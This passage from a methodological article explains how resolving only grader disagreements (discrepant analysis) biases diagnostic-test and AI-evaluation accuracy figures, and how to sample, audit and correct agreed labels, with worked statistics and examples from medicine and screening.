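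Hadgu (1999), in *Discrepant analysis*, rejected the claim about specificity and used a published example to argue that both figures could be substantially too high. Hadgu also objected that researchers should not use a new test to decide who has the disease and then judge the test against that decision. This more basic objection would apply even if the bias were small. In discrepant analysis, the new test's results determine which specimens go to the resolver. If researchers evaluated a different new test on the same specimens, they would send different specimens for retesting and could end up with a different list of infected people.

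Hawkins and colleagues showed that errors in the reference test can push the unresolved figures up or down, depending on where the errors occur, so neither the unresolved nor the resolved figures are always closer to the truth. In their example, resolving the conflicts moved the sensitivity estimate from 5.6 points too low to 3.0 points too high.

Resolving only the disagreements overstates sensitivity in an example from the US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). A new test and a comparison test agree on 211 of 220 people, but both are wrong about seven people, six of whom have the disease. The new test's sensitivity is 90.9% when measured against the comparison test. It rises to 97.8% after a third, perfectly accurate test settles the nine disagreements, but the true value is 86.3%.

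Alonzo and Pepe analyzed real results from 324 people at two clinics in China and Taiwan. An antibody-based test for chlamydia and cell culture were both positive for 20 people and both negative for 294. The two tests disagreed on the other ten, and a DNA test resolved those cases. Alonzo and Pepe then also used the DNA results for the 294 people who were negative on both tests, and two of those results were positive.

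| Example | Measure | Against reference test | Conflicts resolved | Agreed results checked too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkins and colleagues (invented) | Sensitivity | 90.0% | 98.6% | 95.6% |
| | Specificity | 40.0% | 61.3% | 53.1% |
| FDA (invented) | Sensitivity | 90.9% | 97.8% | 86.3% |
| | Specificity | 97.2% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Alonzo and Pepe (real) | Sensitivity | 87.0% | 92.3% | 82.8% |
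| | Specificity | 97.7% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

The last column is less certain for the real data because no test was perfect. Alonzo and Pepe counted anyone positive on either culture or the DNA test as infected, which restored one positive culture result that the DNA test had contradicted. Without that rule, the sensitivity would be 85.7%. Even so, two results among 294 lowered the sensitivity by more than six points. If nine of the 294 (about 3%) had been positive, Alonzo and Pepe's estimate would have fallen to 66.7%.

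### What the FDA advises

The guidance, which is not legally binding, calls discrepant resolution "just a more complicated wrong solution" to the problem of an imperfect reference test. It tells manufacturers that they "should not use outcomes that are altered or updated by discrepant resolution". To get unbiased estimates, they need a resolver that is itself an accepted reference standard, and they must apply it to at least some of the people on whom the two tests agreed.

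The FDA points out that even a coin flip would improve the apparent agreement between the tests. In its example, the two tests agree on 95.9% of people at first and on 99.5% after the resolver's corrections. Flipping a coin for each of the nine disagreements would settle about half of them in the new test's favor and raise agreement to about 98%.

Manufacturers may still retest the conflicting results, as long as they report the retests separately and leave the original table unchanged. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (2019), a systematic review, likewise reports that experts typically advise against discrepant analysis, and describes modified versions that also retest some of the results that agreed.

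Two studies from October 2026 show that practice still varies. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* (Farnsworth, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared a new test for infections of the brain and its lining with established methods. The new test found 222 (85.4%) of the 260 pathogens that the established methods had found. The researchers then investigated only the conflicting results and reported that the figure had "improved" to 95.3%.

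They reported both figures, so readers can see the effect, but the second is accurate only if the 25,712 agreed negative results, which nobody retested, were correct. If both methods had missed a pathogen in 27 of those, about one in 950, the new test's sensitivity would fall back to roughly 85%.

Tai, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, also retested conflicting specimens with a third test but did not change any results. Because they retested only those specimens, they didn't treat the third test as a reference standard or use it to decide which of the first two tests was wrong.

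### From medical tests to AI scores

When two experts grade an AI system's answers, they correspond to the two medical tests, and the adjudicator corresponds to the resolver. So if the adjudicator is always right, the final labels can overstate the graders' accuracy but not understate it. In the invented example of 1,000 answers, the graders were wrong on an average of 116 answers each. They contradict the final labels only on the disagreements the adjudicator decided against them, an average of 75 each. They therefore appear to be 92.5% accurate when they are really 88.4% accurate.

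The AI system itself is in the position of the patients. Its pass rate, the share of its answers that are sound, corresponds to the share of people who have the disease, and Alonzo and Pepe note that resolving conflicts can raise or lower that share. If the adjudicator settles every split correctly, the pass rate works out as:

measured pass rate = true pass rate + jointly accepted flawed share − jointly rejected sound share

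In the invented example, both experts accepted 600 answers. If 75 of the 150 answers they split on are sound, 675 answers pass under the final labels, or 67.5%. But 36 of the 600 are flawed, and five answers that both experts rejected are sound, so the true pass rate is 64.4% and the score is 3.1 points too high.

The bias in the pass rate depends on the difference between the two kinds of concordant error, while the residual label error depends on their sum. If the experts had wrongly accepted 20 answers and wrongly rejected 20 others, 4% of the labels would be wrong, but the pass rate would be exactly right. So an accurate pass rate doesn't mean the individual labels are accurate enough for other purposes, such as testing an automatic judge.

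In practice, the errors may be far from balanced. In Cecil and Freedman's chatbot study, the pass rate for the agreed sections was 99.6% by the annotators' labels but 89.5% at most by the fact-checkers' standard. (The answers included some with deliberately inserted errors, so these figures don't describe ordinary chatbots.)

Missed errors that barely change the pass rate can greatly distort the failure rate. Suppose a model gives 20 dangerous answers out of 1,000, and both graders miss the same ten. The measured pass rate is 99% instead of 98%, but the measured rate of dangerous answers is half the true rate. This matters most for safety evaluations of strong models, where failures are rare and may be hard to spot.

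### Comparing two models

People often use evaluations to choose between models, and bias won't affect all the models equally if one model's flaws are harder to see. Suppose a second model also gives 644 sound answers out of 1,000, but its flaws are easier to see, so the experts jointly accept only six flawed answers. As before, they jointly reject five sound ones.

| | First model | Second model |
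|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 64.4% | 64.4% |
| Flawed answers that both experts accept | 36 | 6 |
| Sound answers that both experts reject | 5 | 5 |
| Measured pass rate | 67.5% | 64.5% |

The two models are equally good, but the first appears three points better. A third model that was truly right 66% of the time, with the same few concordant errors as the second, would score 66.1% and rank below the first despite being better.

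Grading more answers doesn't remove a false gap between models' scores. A false gap of three points could be due to chance with 1,000 separate answers from each model, but with 10,000 from each, the margin of error falls to about 1.3 points and the gap becomes statistically significant.

To detect the problem, an evaluator would need a separate joint acceptance rate for each model. In the example, the experts jointly accept 10.1% of the first model's flawed answers but 1.7% of the second's, and an average over both models would hide the difference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) takes this approach with single AI judges, calculating for each evaluated model how often a judge passes answers on criteria that the answers objectively fail.

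Even if graders treat every model alike, their errors affect strong and weak models differently. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula for a single AI judge that applies equally to labels from two experts and an adjudicator. In a slightly rearranged form, it is:

measured pass rate = true pass rate × (1 − false-fail rate) + (1 − true pass rate) × false-pass rate

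The false-pass rate is the share of flawed answers that get a passing label, and the false-fail rate is the share of sound answers that get a failing one. The paper's illustrative rates are 30% and 10%. At those rates, a model that is right 50% of the time would score 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time would score 84%. The gap between them would shrink from 40 points to 24.

In the invented example, the false-pass rate is 10.1% and the false-fail rate is 0.8%, so the measured gaps between models would be about 11% smaller than the true gaps. If the rates are the same for every model, the ranking stays correct.

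### Scoring automatic judges

Researchers also use reference labels to decide whether an AI judge is good enough to replace human graders. A judge that finds a flaw both experts missed contradicts the label, so the evaluation counts its correct verdict as a mistake. In the invented example, a judge that was right about all 1,000 answers would score 95.9%, because 41 labels are wrong. A judge that repeated the experts' 41 shared errors and made no others would score 100%.

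For judges between these extremes, the score depends on how much their errors overlap with the labels' errors. The identity for d from the two-grader case still applies, with the labels as the second grader. A judge that is wrong on 3% of the answers would score 92.9% if none of its errors coincided with the 4.1% of labels that are wrong, and 98.9% if all of them did. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) simulated the same effect for medical diagnosis. It calculated the best and worst scores that a diagnostic model could get from imperfect labels, assuming that the model's errors overlapped with the labels' errors as much or as little as possible.

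In the chatbot study, GPT-5's precision as a judge was 2% against the agreed labels but 90% after adjudication. An evaluator who saw only the first figure would have rejected a judge that was finding real errors.

Some researchers use a judge's measured error rates to correct the scores it gives AI models. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* estimates those rates by comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels, which it treats as true. But *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if the labels contain errors, the comparison measures agreement with the labelers. The judge that repeats the experts' 41 errors would appear to need no correction, so the first model's score would stay at 67.5%.

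*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* also offers a correction for human error. The correction requires known human error rates and, like the simpler latent class models, assumes conditional independence, which fails when some flaws are hard for both the judge and the human graders to see.

### Re-checking the judge's mistakes

An obvious remedy is to re-examine the cases where the judge and the labels conflict. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) did this for 40 proofs on which automatic judges and a human grader had reached opposite verdicts. A stronger model, GPT-5.5, graded the proofs again without seeing either verdict and agreed with the judges 45% of the time. Some disputes were about convention, such as whether a proof may cite a classical theorem without proving it. The paper concludes only that these disagreements were "not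 mostly clear-cut judge mistakes", since another model's opinion doesn't prove the human wrong.

Changing the labels wherever GPT-5.5 agreed with the judges would have been discrepant analysis, with the judges as the new test. Suppose a judge matches 900 of 1,000 labels, and a perfect re-check of the other 100 finds the judge right on 45. Correcting those 45 labels raises its score from 90% to 94.5%. But if 27 of the 900 matching verdicts are errors that the judge and the labels share, its true accuracy is 91.8%.

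Re-checking only disagreements works better for comparing two judges than for measuring the accuracy of either. When both judges give the same pass-or-fail verdict on an item, they are both right or both wrong, so the item doesn't affect the difference between their accuracies. A perfect adjudicator who reviewed only their disagreements could therefore measure that difference exactly, but not how accurate each judge is.

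*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared a judge called JEV with OpenAI's GPT-6 by having a human annotator review cases where the two disagreed. On JudgeBench, one of three task sets, the annotator reviewed 69 disagreements and sided with GPT-6 on 57 and with JEV on one. On two of the three sets, the human's decisions favored GPT-6 by 1.7 and 3.3 accuracy points more than the original benchmark labels did, so the original labels had understated its advantage. The researchers also recalculated each judge's accuracy using the human's decisions in place of the disputed labels, but they call the result "a sensitivity analysis, not a new accuracy".

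*Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of AI safety papers, gives a similar warning. Two models labeled the papers, and one of the study's authors settled 131 conflicting labels. The author's decision matched the main model's label in 73% of these cases and the second model's in 27%. Neither figure measures accuracy across the whole collection. The main model could be right on 99% of all labels or far fewer, depending on how often both models made the same mistake.

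## How should agreed items be sampled and re-checked?

Hawkins and colleagues worked out the statistics of sampling agreed results for medical tests, and they credit the idea to a 1998 paper by Meier. The calculations are short, but it is harder to find an auditor (the person who re-checks the sample) who can see what both graders missed.

### Drawing the sample

The evaluator first freezes the graders' verdicts so that nobody can change them after learning which items the auditor will see. If graders revised only those items, the sample would no longer represent the rest.

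The evaluator next divides the agreed items into strata, which are groups to be sampled separately. Accepted and rejected answers belong in different strata, because errors in the two groups push the score in opposite directions. Dividing the items by subject or by the AI model that wrote the answer can also help, especially if readers will want a separate error rate for each. But if there are too many strata, each gets only a few checks.

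A computer then picks items at random within each stratum. Ding and Wu, for example, published their random seed, which lets others repeat the draw. The auditor grades the selected items without seeing the earlier verdicts, and the evaluator weights the results by the size of each stratum.

Drawing the sample at random lets the evaluator generalize from it. Suppose an auditor re-checks 200 of the 850 agreed answers in the invented example and finds ten wrong labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* explains that the checked labels in an audit establish very little on their own. In this example, they show only that between 10 and 660 of the 850 labels are wrong, because the other 650 could all be right or all be wrong. If the 200 were a random sample, both of those outcomes are extremely unlikely.

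### From the sample to an estimate

Suppose the audit of the invented example goes as follows:

| Stratum | Agreed answers | Re-checked | Wrong labels found | Error rate | Estimated wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both experts accepted | 600 | 150 | 9 | 6% | 36 |
| Both experts rejected | 250 | 50 | 1 | 2% | 5 |
| Total | 850 | 200 | 10 | | 41 |

The general formula is:

estimated error rate = sum over strata of (stratum share × error rate found)

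Weighting each stratum's error rate by its share of all agreed items gives an estimate of (600/850 × 6%) + (250/850 × 2%), or 4.8% of the agreed labels. That is 41 wrong labels, which gives the residual label error of 4.1% calculated earlier.

If p is the error rate found in a stratum and n is the number of items re-checked there, the variance of the estimate is:

variance = sum over strata of (stratum share² × p(1 − p)/n)

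To get the variance of the number of wrong labels, the evaluator uses the number of items in each stratum instead of its share. In the example, 600² × 0.06 × 0.94/150 plus 250² × 0.02 × 0.98/50 is about 160. The square root is 12.6, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of about 25. The estimate of 41 wrong labels therefore has a rough 95% range of 16 to 66.

This range is slightly too wide because it doesn't account for the auditor having already checked a quarter of the accepted answers and a fifth of the rejected ones. The finite-population correction multiplies each stratum's term by the fraction of its items that remain unchecked, which narrows the range to between 19 and 63.

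A bigger problem is that the calculation assumes a bell-shaped spread of results, which fits poorly when there are few errors. For the rejected answers alone, the calculation gives an error rate between −1.9% and 5.9%, or at most 15 wrong rejections out of 250. An exact interval, calculated from the probability of each possible number of errors, runs from 0.05% to 10.6%, so up to 26 could be wrong.

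The range can also be calculated with the bootstrap. A computer draws many new samples from the re-checked items, with replacement, and recalculates the estimate for each. The spread of these estimates gives the range, which can be lopsided. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) uses the bootstrap because one procedure covers many quantities, including differences between models, without a new formula for each. However, the bootstrap fails if the auditor finds no errors in a stratum, because every new sample from that stratum also contains no errors and the stratum's range shrinks to zero.

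A simulation can avoid this by drawing each stratum's error rate from a spread of rates compatible with its sample. With the Jeffreys prior, a common neutral starting assumption, the example's range is about 23 to 74 wrong labels before the finite-population correction. The top is higher than the simple formula's because one error in 50 checks is weak evidence that nearly all the rejections are correct.

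The product-listing audit shows how finding no errors in a sampled stratum can make an accuracy estimate look too certain. Scarinci and colleagues estimate that 97.9% of their final labels are correct, with a range of 96.7% to 99.0%. That range assumes the unanimous listings have no errors, because the expert found none in a sample of 100. But those listings make up about 36% of the dataset, and a true error rate of 3% among them would lower overall accuracy by 1.1 percentage points.

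### How many items to check

If a proportion p of the labels in a stratum is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n random checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 5% and 59 checks, this is 4.8%. An evaluator who finds no errors in 59 checks can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. The table gives the number of checks needed for other limits, and for an audit that allows one error:

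| To support an error rate below | Checks if no error is found | Checks if one error is found |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

When a sample contains no errors, 3/n closely approximates the upper limit. For example, 100 checks without an error support a rate below about 3%. These numbers apply to each stratum separately, so 59 clean checks spread over ten subjects provide little evidence about any one subject. Small strata need somewhat fewer checks. For the 600 accepted answers, 235 clean checks would be enough to support a rate below 1%.

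An audit can easily fail to support an error limit that the labels meet. If 2% of the labels are wrong, 59 checks have a 70% chance of finding at least one error. The evaluator should plan a larger sample unless the true error rate is likely to be far below the limit.

The evaluator should also fix the sample size in advance. Suppose they stop after 59 checks if they find no errors, but continue to 93 if they find one. If the true error rate is exactly 5%, they will wrongly report a rate below 5% about 7.5% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

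### Checking more where errors are likelier

Neyman allocation divides a fixed number of checks between strata to minimize the variance of the estimate. Each stratum gets checks in proportion to N√(p(1 − p)), where N is its size and p its expected error rate, so larger strata and those with error rates closer to 50% get more. In the running example, the best division of the 200 checks would be 161 accepted answers and 39 rejected ones, which would barely improve the estimate over the 150 and 50 already used.

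The gain is larger when something separates likely errors from unlikely ones. In an earlier example, a model flagged 40 of the 600 jointly accepted answers. Of those 40, 24 were flawed, as were 12 of the 560 unflagged answers. With 150 checks, the evaluator could check all 40 flagged answers and a random 110 of the rest. The margin of error for the estimated number of flawed answers would be about ±14, compared with ±20 for a simple random sample of 150. A simple random sample would need about 250 checks to do as well. Unlike the targeted searches described earlier, this design also covers the answers that the model didn't flag.

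The error rates are unknown beforehand, so an evaluator may need a small pilot audit to estimate them. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* describes a method that starts with ten checks per stratum. It adjusts the pilot results slightly, because a stratum with an estimated error rate of exactly zero would get too few further checks. The method then counts the pilot items as known and uses the later checks to estimate the error rate only among the remaining items. Simply pooling the two sets of checks can bias the estimate, because the pilot results influence how many later checks each stratum gets.

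If a pilot is impractical, a good default is to make the number of checks in each stratum proportional to its size. The same paper simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions, using the answer key as the auditor and stratifying the answers by the model's stated confidence. With 200 checks, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points when every stratum got the same number of checks, and 2.46 when the number was proportional to stratum size. Perfect Neyman allocation, which requires knowing the answers in advance, lowered it only to 2.41.

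### Using a model's suspicion scores

An evaluator can give each item its own chance of selection instead of sorting items into groups. In *Active Statistical Inference* (2024), Zrnic and Candès use a model's predictions for all the items and collect human labels mainly where the model is likely to be most wrong. Prediction-powered inference, an earlier method, also uses human labels to correct a model's predictions, but gives every item the same chance of selection.

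In an audit, the model would estimate the probability that each agreed label is wrong. The contribution of each item to the estimated number of errors is then:

prediction + (auditor's finding − prediction) ÷ chance of selection

The auditor's finding is 1 if the label is wrong and 0 if it is right. An item outside the sample contributes only its prediction. Suppose the model gives a label a 10% probability of being wrong, and the item has a 20% chance of selection. The item contributes 0.1 if the auditor doesn't check it, 4.6 if the auditor finds an error and −0.4 if the auditor finds none. Its average contribution is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 4.6 = 1 if the label is wrong, and 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0 if it is right. The estimate is therefore correct on average even if the model's predictions are poor.

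Poor predictions can still make the estimate very imprecise. If an item has a 1% chance of selection and the auditor finds its label wrong, that item adds about 100 errors to the estimate. This is a particular risk with joint acceptances, because the model may also miss a flaw that two experts missed. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, demonstrated the problem with survey data on approval of a presidential candidate. When they trained their model on little data, choosing respondents by its uncertainty gave less precise results than choosing them at random.

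Zrnic and Candès address this by mixing the model-based selection chances with equal ones. If an evaluator can check 150 of 600 answers, equal selection would give each answer a 25% chance. An even mixture gives every answer at least a 12.5% chance, so each error found counts as about eight errors at most in the estimate. Li and colleagues choose the mixture according to how well the uncertainty scores predict the model's errors, moving closer to equal chances when the scores are unreliable.

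Evaluators who want to stop as soon as the result is precise enough can use a confidence sequence, a range that remains valid however often they look at it. Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, combined this with sampling in which a model helps choose the records to check. They tested the method on 33,403 labels for wildlife records from Kenya. Estimating the error rate to within two percentage points took a median of 603 checks, compared with 814 under random sampling. On three other datasets, guided sampling reduced the number of checks by 4% to 19%. These audits covered ordinary labels, and a model may be less able to predict errors in labels that two graders agreed on.

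Lin and colleagues' method can also direct checks toward the labels that most affect a final score. In the Kenyan data, experts' corrections lowered a measure of species diversity from 8.16 to 4.94, because errors such as mistaking cattle for lions matter more than confusing two common species. Similarly, someone who mainly wants to know how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice should check more of the answers that could be dangerous.

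### When the auditor makes mistakes

The calculations so far assume that the auditor is always right. If the auditor repeats some of the graders' mistakes but rarely overturns correct labels, the error rate found is a lower bound on the true rate.

Let s be the auditor's detection rate, the share of wrong labels that the auditor overturns. Let f be the false-alarm rate, the share of correct labels that the auditor overturns. If the true error rate is p, the observed rate will be sp + f(1 − p) on average. Solving for p gives:

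corrected rate = (observed rate − f) ÷ (s − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* uses the same correction for AI judges. If the auditor overturns 6% of the labels, with s = 0.6 and f = 0.01, the corrected rate is 0.05 ÷ 0.59, or 8.5%. That is about 51 flawed answers among the 600 accepted, instead of 36.

The detection rate must be the rate for errors that both graders made. In the earlier example of easy and hard flaws, an expert caught 70% of all flaws but only 45% of those that two other experts had missed. If there are no false alarms, an observed error rate of 6% implies a true rate of 8.6% with the first figure and 13.3% with the second.

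False alarms matter most when errors are rare. If only 1% of the labels were wrong, an auditor who caught 60% of the errors (s = 0.6) and wrongly overturned 1% of the correct labels (f = 0.01) would overturn about 1.6% of all labels, so the observed rate would no longer be a minimum for the true error rate.

The correction also makes the estimate less precise. Dividing by 0.59 widens the margin of error for the accepted answers from ±3.8 to ±6.4 percentage points. As Fiedler warns, the estimate becomes unstable when s and f are close together. The evaluator also has to estimate s and f, and doing so from 50 flawed and 100 sound answers widens the margin to about ±7.4 points. Re-checking more agreed items cannot remove this added uncertainty. Most of it comes from f, so it makes sense to test the auditor on more sound answers than flawed ones. The allocation formula in *From Self-Confidence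 to Statistical Accuracy* gives a ratio of a little over two to one in this case.

Error rates measured on one AI system's answers may not apply to another's. Fiedler compared two models' answers to biology questions, using two other models as judges. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma 3 than for Qwen 2.5. Correcting both models' scores with a single set of judge error rates could make the less accurate model appear better, with high apparent confidence. A human auditor may also find one model's flaws harder to see, so an evaluator comparing models should measure s and f for each.

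### Testing the auditor with planted flaws

To estimate s, the evaluator needs answers known to contain flaws. One method is to insert a flaw into each of a set of sound answers and mix them into the audit without telling the auditor which they are. If the auditor catches 30 of 50 planted flaws, the estimate of s is 60%. The evaluator can estimate f from answers that have been established as sound in some other way.

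Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. People can only plant mistakes they recognize as mistakes, which excludes misconceptions shared by the whole field. A planted error may also clash with the rest of the answer, whereas a model that makes a mistake often builds a consistent argument around it. And two experts have already missed any natural flaw in the answers they both accepted. If the auditor catches 90% of planted flaws but only 60% of natural ones, correcting with the 90% rate gives an error rate of 5.6% instead of 8.5%.

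One improvement is to show the planted flaws to two graders first and keep only those that both miss. Cecil and Freedman's study of medical chatbot answers provides some suitable examples, because every annotator apparently missed the inserted error in 35 sections.

Another source is natural flaws from the splits, where one grader caught the flaw and the other missed it. Because one grader missed them, these flaws tend to be harder to catch than flaws in general. In the example of easy and hard flaws, a third expert would catch 53% of them, compared with 70% of all flaws and 45% of the flaws that both graders missed. The 53% is much closer to the 45% than the 70% is, though still too high.

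The evaluator could also apply a much stronger check to a random part of the audit sample, including items on which the auditor found nothing wrong. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which is about language models that label online content, recommends such a subsample because it has the same mix of items as the main sample. But it contains few errors. If the auditor catches 60% of errors and the true rate is 8.5%, 30 randomly chosen items that the auditor passed will contain about one missed error on average.

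### Making the re-check stronger

It is better to have an auditor who misses little than to correct for one who misses a lot. The best way to reduce the auditor's misses depends on why the graders missed the flaws. If they were in a hurry, the auditor needs more time, and could solve the problem independently before reading the AI's answer. If they relied on memory, the auditor should look up each factual claim. If they saw shortened outputs or an unreliable answer key, the auditor needs the full text and the original sources.

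Some checks depend less on human judgement. A computer can recalculate a total or run a program on difficult inputs. In one CyberGym task, Ding and Wu showed that a repair was incomplete by constructing an input that still crashed the program. For mathematics, someone can translate a proof into the language of a proof checker such as Lean, which then verifies every step. A person still has to confirm that the translated statement matches the original question, and failing to translate a proof doesn't show that the proof is wrong.

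The auditor should not be able to tell which items the graders agreed on. An auditor who knows that two experts passed an answer may defer to them, or may expect hidden errors and become too suspicious. The evaluator can prevent both by mixing agreed items with disputed ones in random order and hiding all earlier verdicts and comments.

Re-checking splits also gives an estimate of the adjudicator's errors, which count toward the residual label error. In the invented example, if the adjudicator misjudged five of 50 re-checked splits, about 15 of all 150 splits would have the wrong label.

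Audits often include a second check of overturned labels. This reduces false alarms, but it cannot recover errors that the auditor missed. If an audit includes this check, the evaluator should also apply it to the planted flaws and the known sound answers, so that s and f describe the whole process.

### What to do with the result

The evaluator should calculate the error rate before changing any labels, then correct the wrong labels the audit found. In the invented example, correcting ten labels leaves an estimated 31 concordant errors among the 650 agreed answers that nobody re-checked. The evaluator can't correct those, because the audit estimates how many there are but doesn't identify them.

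If a stratum's error rate is too high for the intended use, the evaluator can re-grade the whole stratum with the stronger check. For the accepted answers, this would take another 450 readings to find about 27 errors, or about 17 per error. That may be worthwhile for a benchmark that will be used for years. If most of the errors share a cause, such as a gap in the rubric, it may be enough to fix the cause and re-grade the affected answers. The evaluator then needs a new random sample to estimate the error rate of the new labels.

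When re-grading is too expensive, the evaluator can still report an adjusted score. In the example, the audit's estimates lower the pass rate from 67.5% to 64.4%, with a margin of error of about 2.2 percentage points after the finite-population correction. An audit of this size is therefore too small to rank two models only a point or two apart. Scarinci and colleagues similarly advise treating differences of less than about two points on their dataset as unresolved.

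If the audit finds no errors, the evaluator should report the upper limit on the error rate and say whether that limit allows for errors the auditor might have missed.

The most useful thing to publish is a table with the number of agreed items in each stratum, the number re-checked and the number overturned. Readers can then calculate their own estimates and ranges. If items had different chances of selection, the evaluator should publish those too. Readers also need to know the auditor's qualifications, what they could see, which tools they used, and how the evaluator estimated s and f. Publishing the original labels next to the corrected ones lets others repeat the audit.

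The report should also state how the evaluator counted "unsure" verdicts, preferably under a rule chosen in advance. In the study by Scarinci and colleagues, counting all six as errors would raise the estimated residual label error from 2.1% to 3.0%.

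## Would more graders, or more varied ones, remove the shared errors?

An audit measures concordant errors after the graders have made them. Adding a third grader, or choosing graders who are less alike, can prevent such errors, but neither helps with a flaw that every available expert would miss.

### Larger panels

Suppose a single objection is enough to send an output to the adjudicator. The table shows the share of flawed outputs that all the graders would miss under three assumptions. Under all three, one expert working alone misses 30% of flaws.

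| Graders | Independent errors | Easy and hard flaws | Some flaws fool everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 15.3% | 15.3% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 8.3% | 12.1% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 2.5% | 11.3% |

The "easy and hard" column continues the earlier example, in which experts miss half of the flaws 5% of the time and the other half 55% of the time. Five graders together miss far fewer flaws than two, but still ten times as many as they would if their errors were independent. In the last column, every expert misses 11.3% of the flaws because of a shared false belief, and experts miss each of the other flaws 21.1% of the time. Extra graders soon stop helping because they all hold the same belief.

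The last two columns are identical for one or two graders, so an evaluator who knew exactly how often one grader and two graders miss flaws still could not tell whether five would miss 2.5% or 11.3%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) makes the same point about AI models, whose pairwise correlations don't determine how often they all fail together. On one set of mathematics problems, all the models failed on the same 5.2% of questions, about 2.5 times the share predicted from pairwise correlations.

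The gains in the table also disappear if the panel decides by majority vote. Five graders voting would miss 59% of the hard flaws, more than the 55% that one expert misses. Over all flaws, they would miss 29.7%, almost the same as a single grader.

Few experiments have varied the size or make-up of a panel of human experts, and those described here did not involve AI outputs. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* describes a randomized trial by Gartlehner and colleagues in which one person screening abstracts missed 13.4% of the relevant studies and two people missed 2.5%. If the two people's errors had been independent, they would have missed 1.8%, which is within the trial's margin of error.

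A second reader helped much less in *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009), which followed 106,093 breast scans in the Netherlands. One radiologist found 63.9% of the cancers. Counting every scan that either of two radiologists called abnormal raised this to only 68.8%, whereas independent errors would have given 87%. The second radiologist could see the first one's opinion, although the rule was to decide before looking. Some of the "missed" cancers developed only after the scan, so more readers could not have found them.

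Blinding may have made a difference. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, a second radiologist who worked blind raised the number of cancers found by 13%, from 616 to 698, and the number of false alarms from 2,312 to 2,842.

### Different kinds of expert

Varied graders can in principle share fewer errors than independent ones. Suppose that a biologist and a statistician grade the same outputs, half of which have a biological flaw and half a statistical one. Each misses 5% of the flaws in their own field and 55% of those in the other's, or 30% overall. If their misses were independent, both would miss 9% of the flaws. Instead, both miss only 2.75%, because the flaws that are hard for one are easy for the other. Two biologists would both miss 15.3%.

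The adjudicator then has to recognize which of the two is right. Duijm and colleagues also had radiographers, the staff who take the images, read every scan in pairs. The radiographers caught 64 cancers that the two radiologists had missed. Radiologists who reviewed the radiographers' findings sent 36 of these women for further tests and dismissed the other 28. They dismissed 591 findings in total, so most of the dismissals were correct. An adjudicator with the same training as the graders who missed a flaw may overrule the one who caught it. The study also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from using a different profession and how much from having more readers.

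Gommers, Abbey and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Radiologists' Assessments to Explore Pairing Strategies for Optimized Double Reading*, simulated different ways of pairing radiologists, using data from 3.2 million examinations in Sweden, England and Norway. Pairing radiologists who found similar shares of cancers was worse than pairing them at random. In England, for example, at least one of the pair flagged 81.2% of cancers when radiologists were paired this way, compared with 85.4% when they were paired at random. Pairing strong readers with weak ones was not significantly better than random pairing.

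A small example shows why similar pairs do worse. If two readers each miss 20% of cancers and two others each miss 40%, each mixed pair misses 8%, while the similar pairs miss 4% and 16%, an average of 10%. But in the simulation, each radiologist had one skill level and each scan had one difficulty level, so it could not represent a pair like the biologist and the statistician, who are equally good overall but at different things.

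Experts seem to notice different things when they answer open questions. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), experts who listed the limitations of cancer research papers generally named different, complementary ones, while language models tended to name the same ones. This suggests that human graders can differ in useful ways, but it doesn't show how often two experts would pass the same flawed paper.

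### Different instructions

Giving similar graders different instructions would be cheaper. Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000) tested this approach in *Are the Perspectives Really Different?* with 30 students, who looked for defects in one of two descriptions of planned software. Each student read as a user, a designer or a tester, and followed a procedure written for that role. The three groups found largely the same defects, with no significant difference between them.

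The two documents contained 59 known defects, and 15 students read each document. All 15 missed the same 11 defects. If every defect had been equally hard to find and the students' errors had been independent, all 15 would have missed only about one. Assigning the students different roles evidently did not remove the differences in difficulty.

Instructions to look for specific defects have worked better, but the results are mixed. Regnell and colleagues summarize an American experiment in which readers assigned to particular classes of defect found more of those than readers with a checklist or no guidance, and did no worse on other defects. A replication with professional developers confirmed the result, but two European replications did not. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes laboratory searches for rare objects in which observers also missed fewer targets when each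 looked for a different kind.

An evaluator could similarly ask one grader to check every citation and another to check every calculation. Telling one grader to assume the answer contains a flaw might counter the habit of passing whatever looks acceptable, though it would probably cause more false alarms. None of these experiments tested that instruction.

### Panels of language models

Extra model graders cost little, so researchers have tested much larger panels of them. They often express the result as an effective number of votes, meaning the number of independent judges that would provide as much information. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ:

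effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

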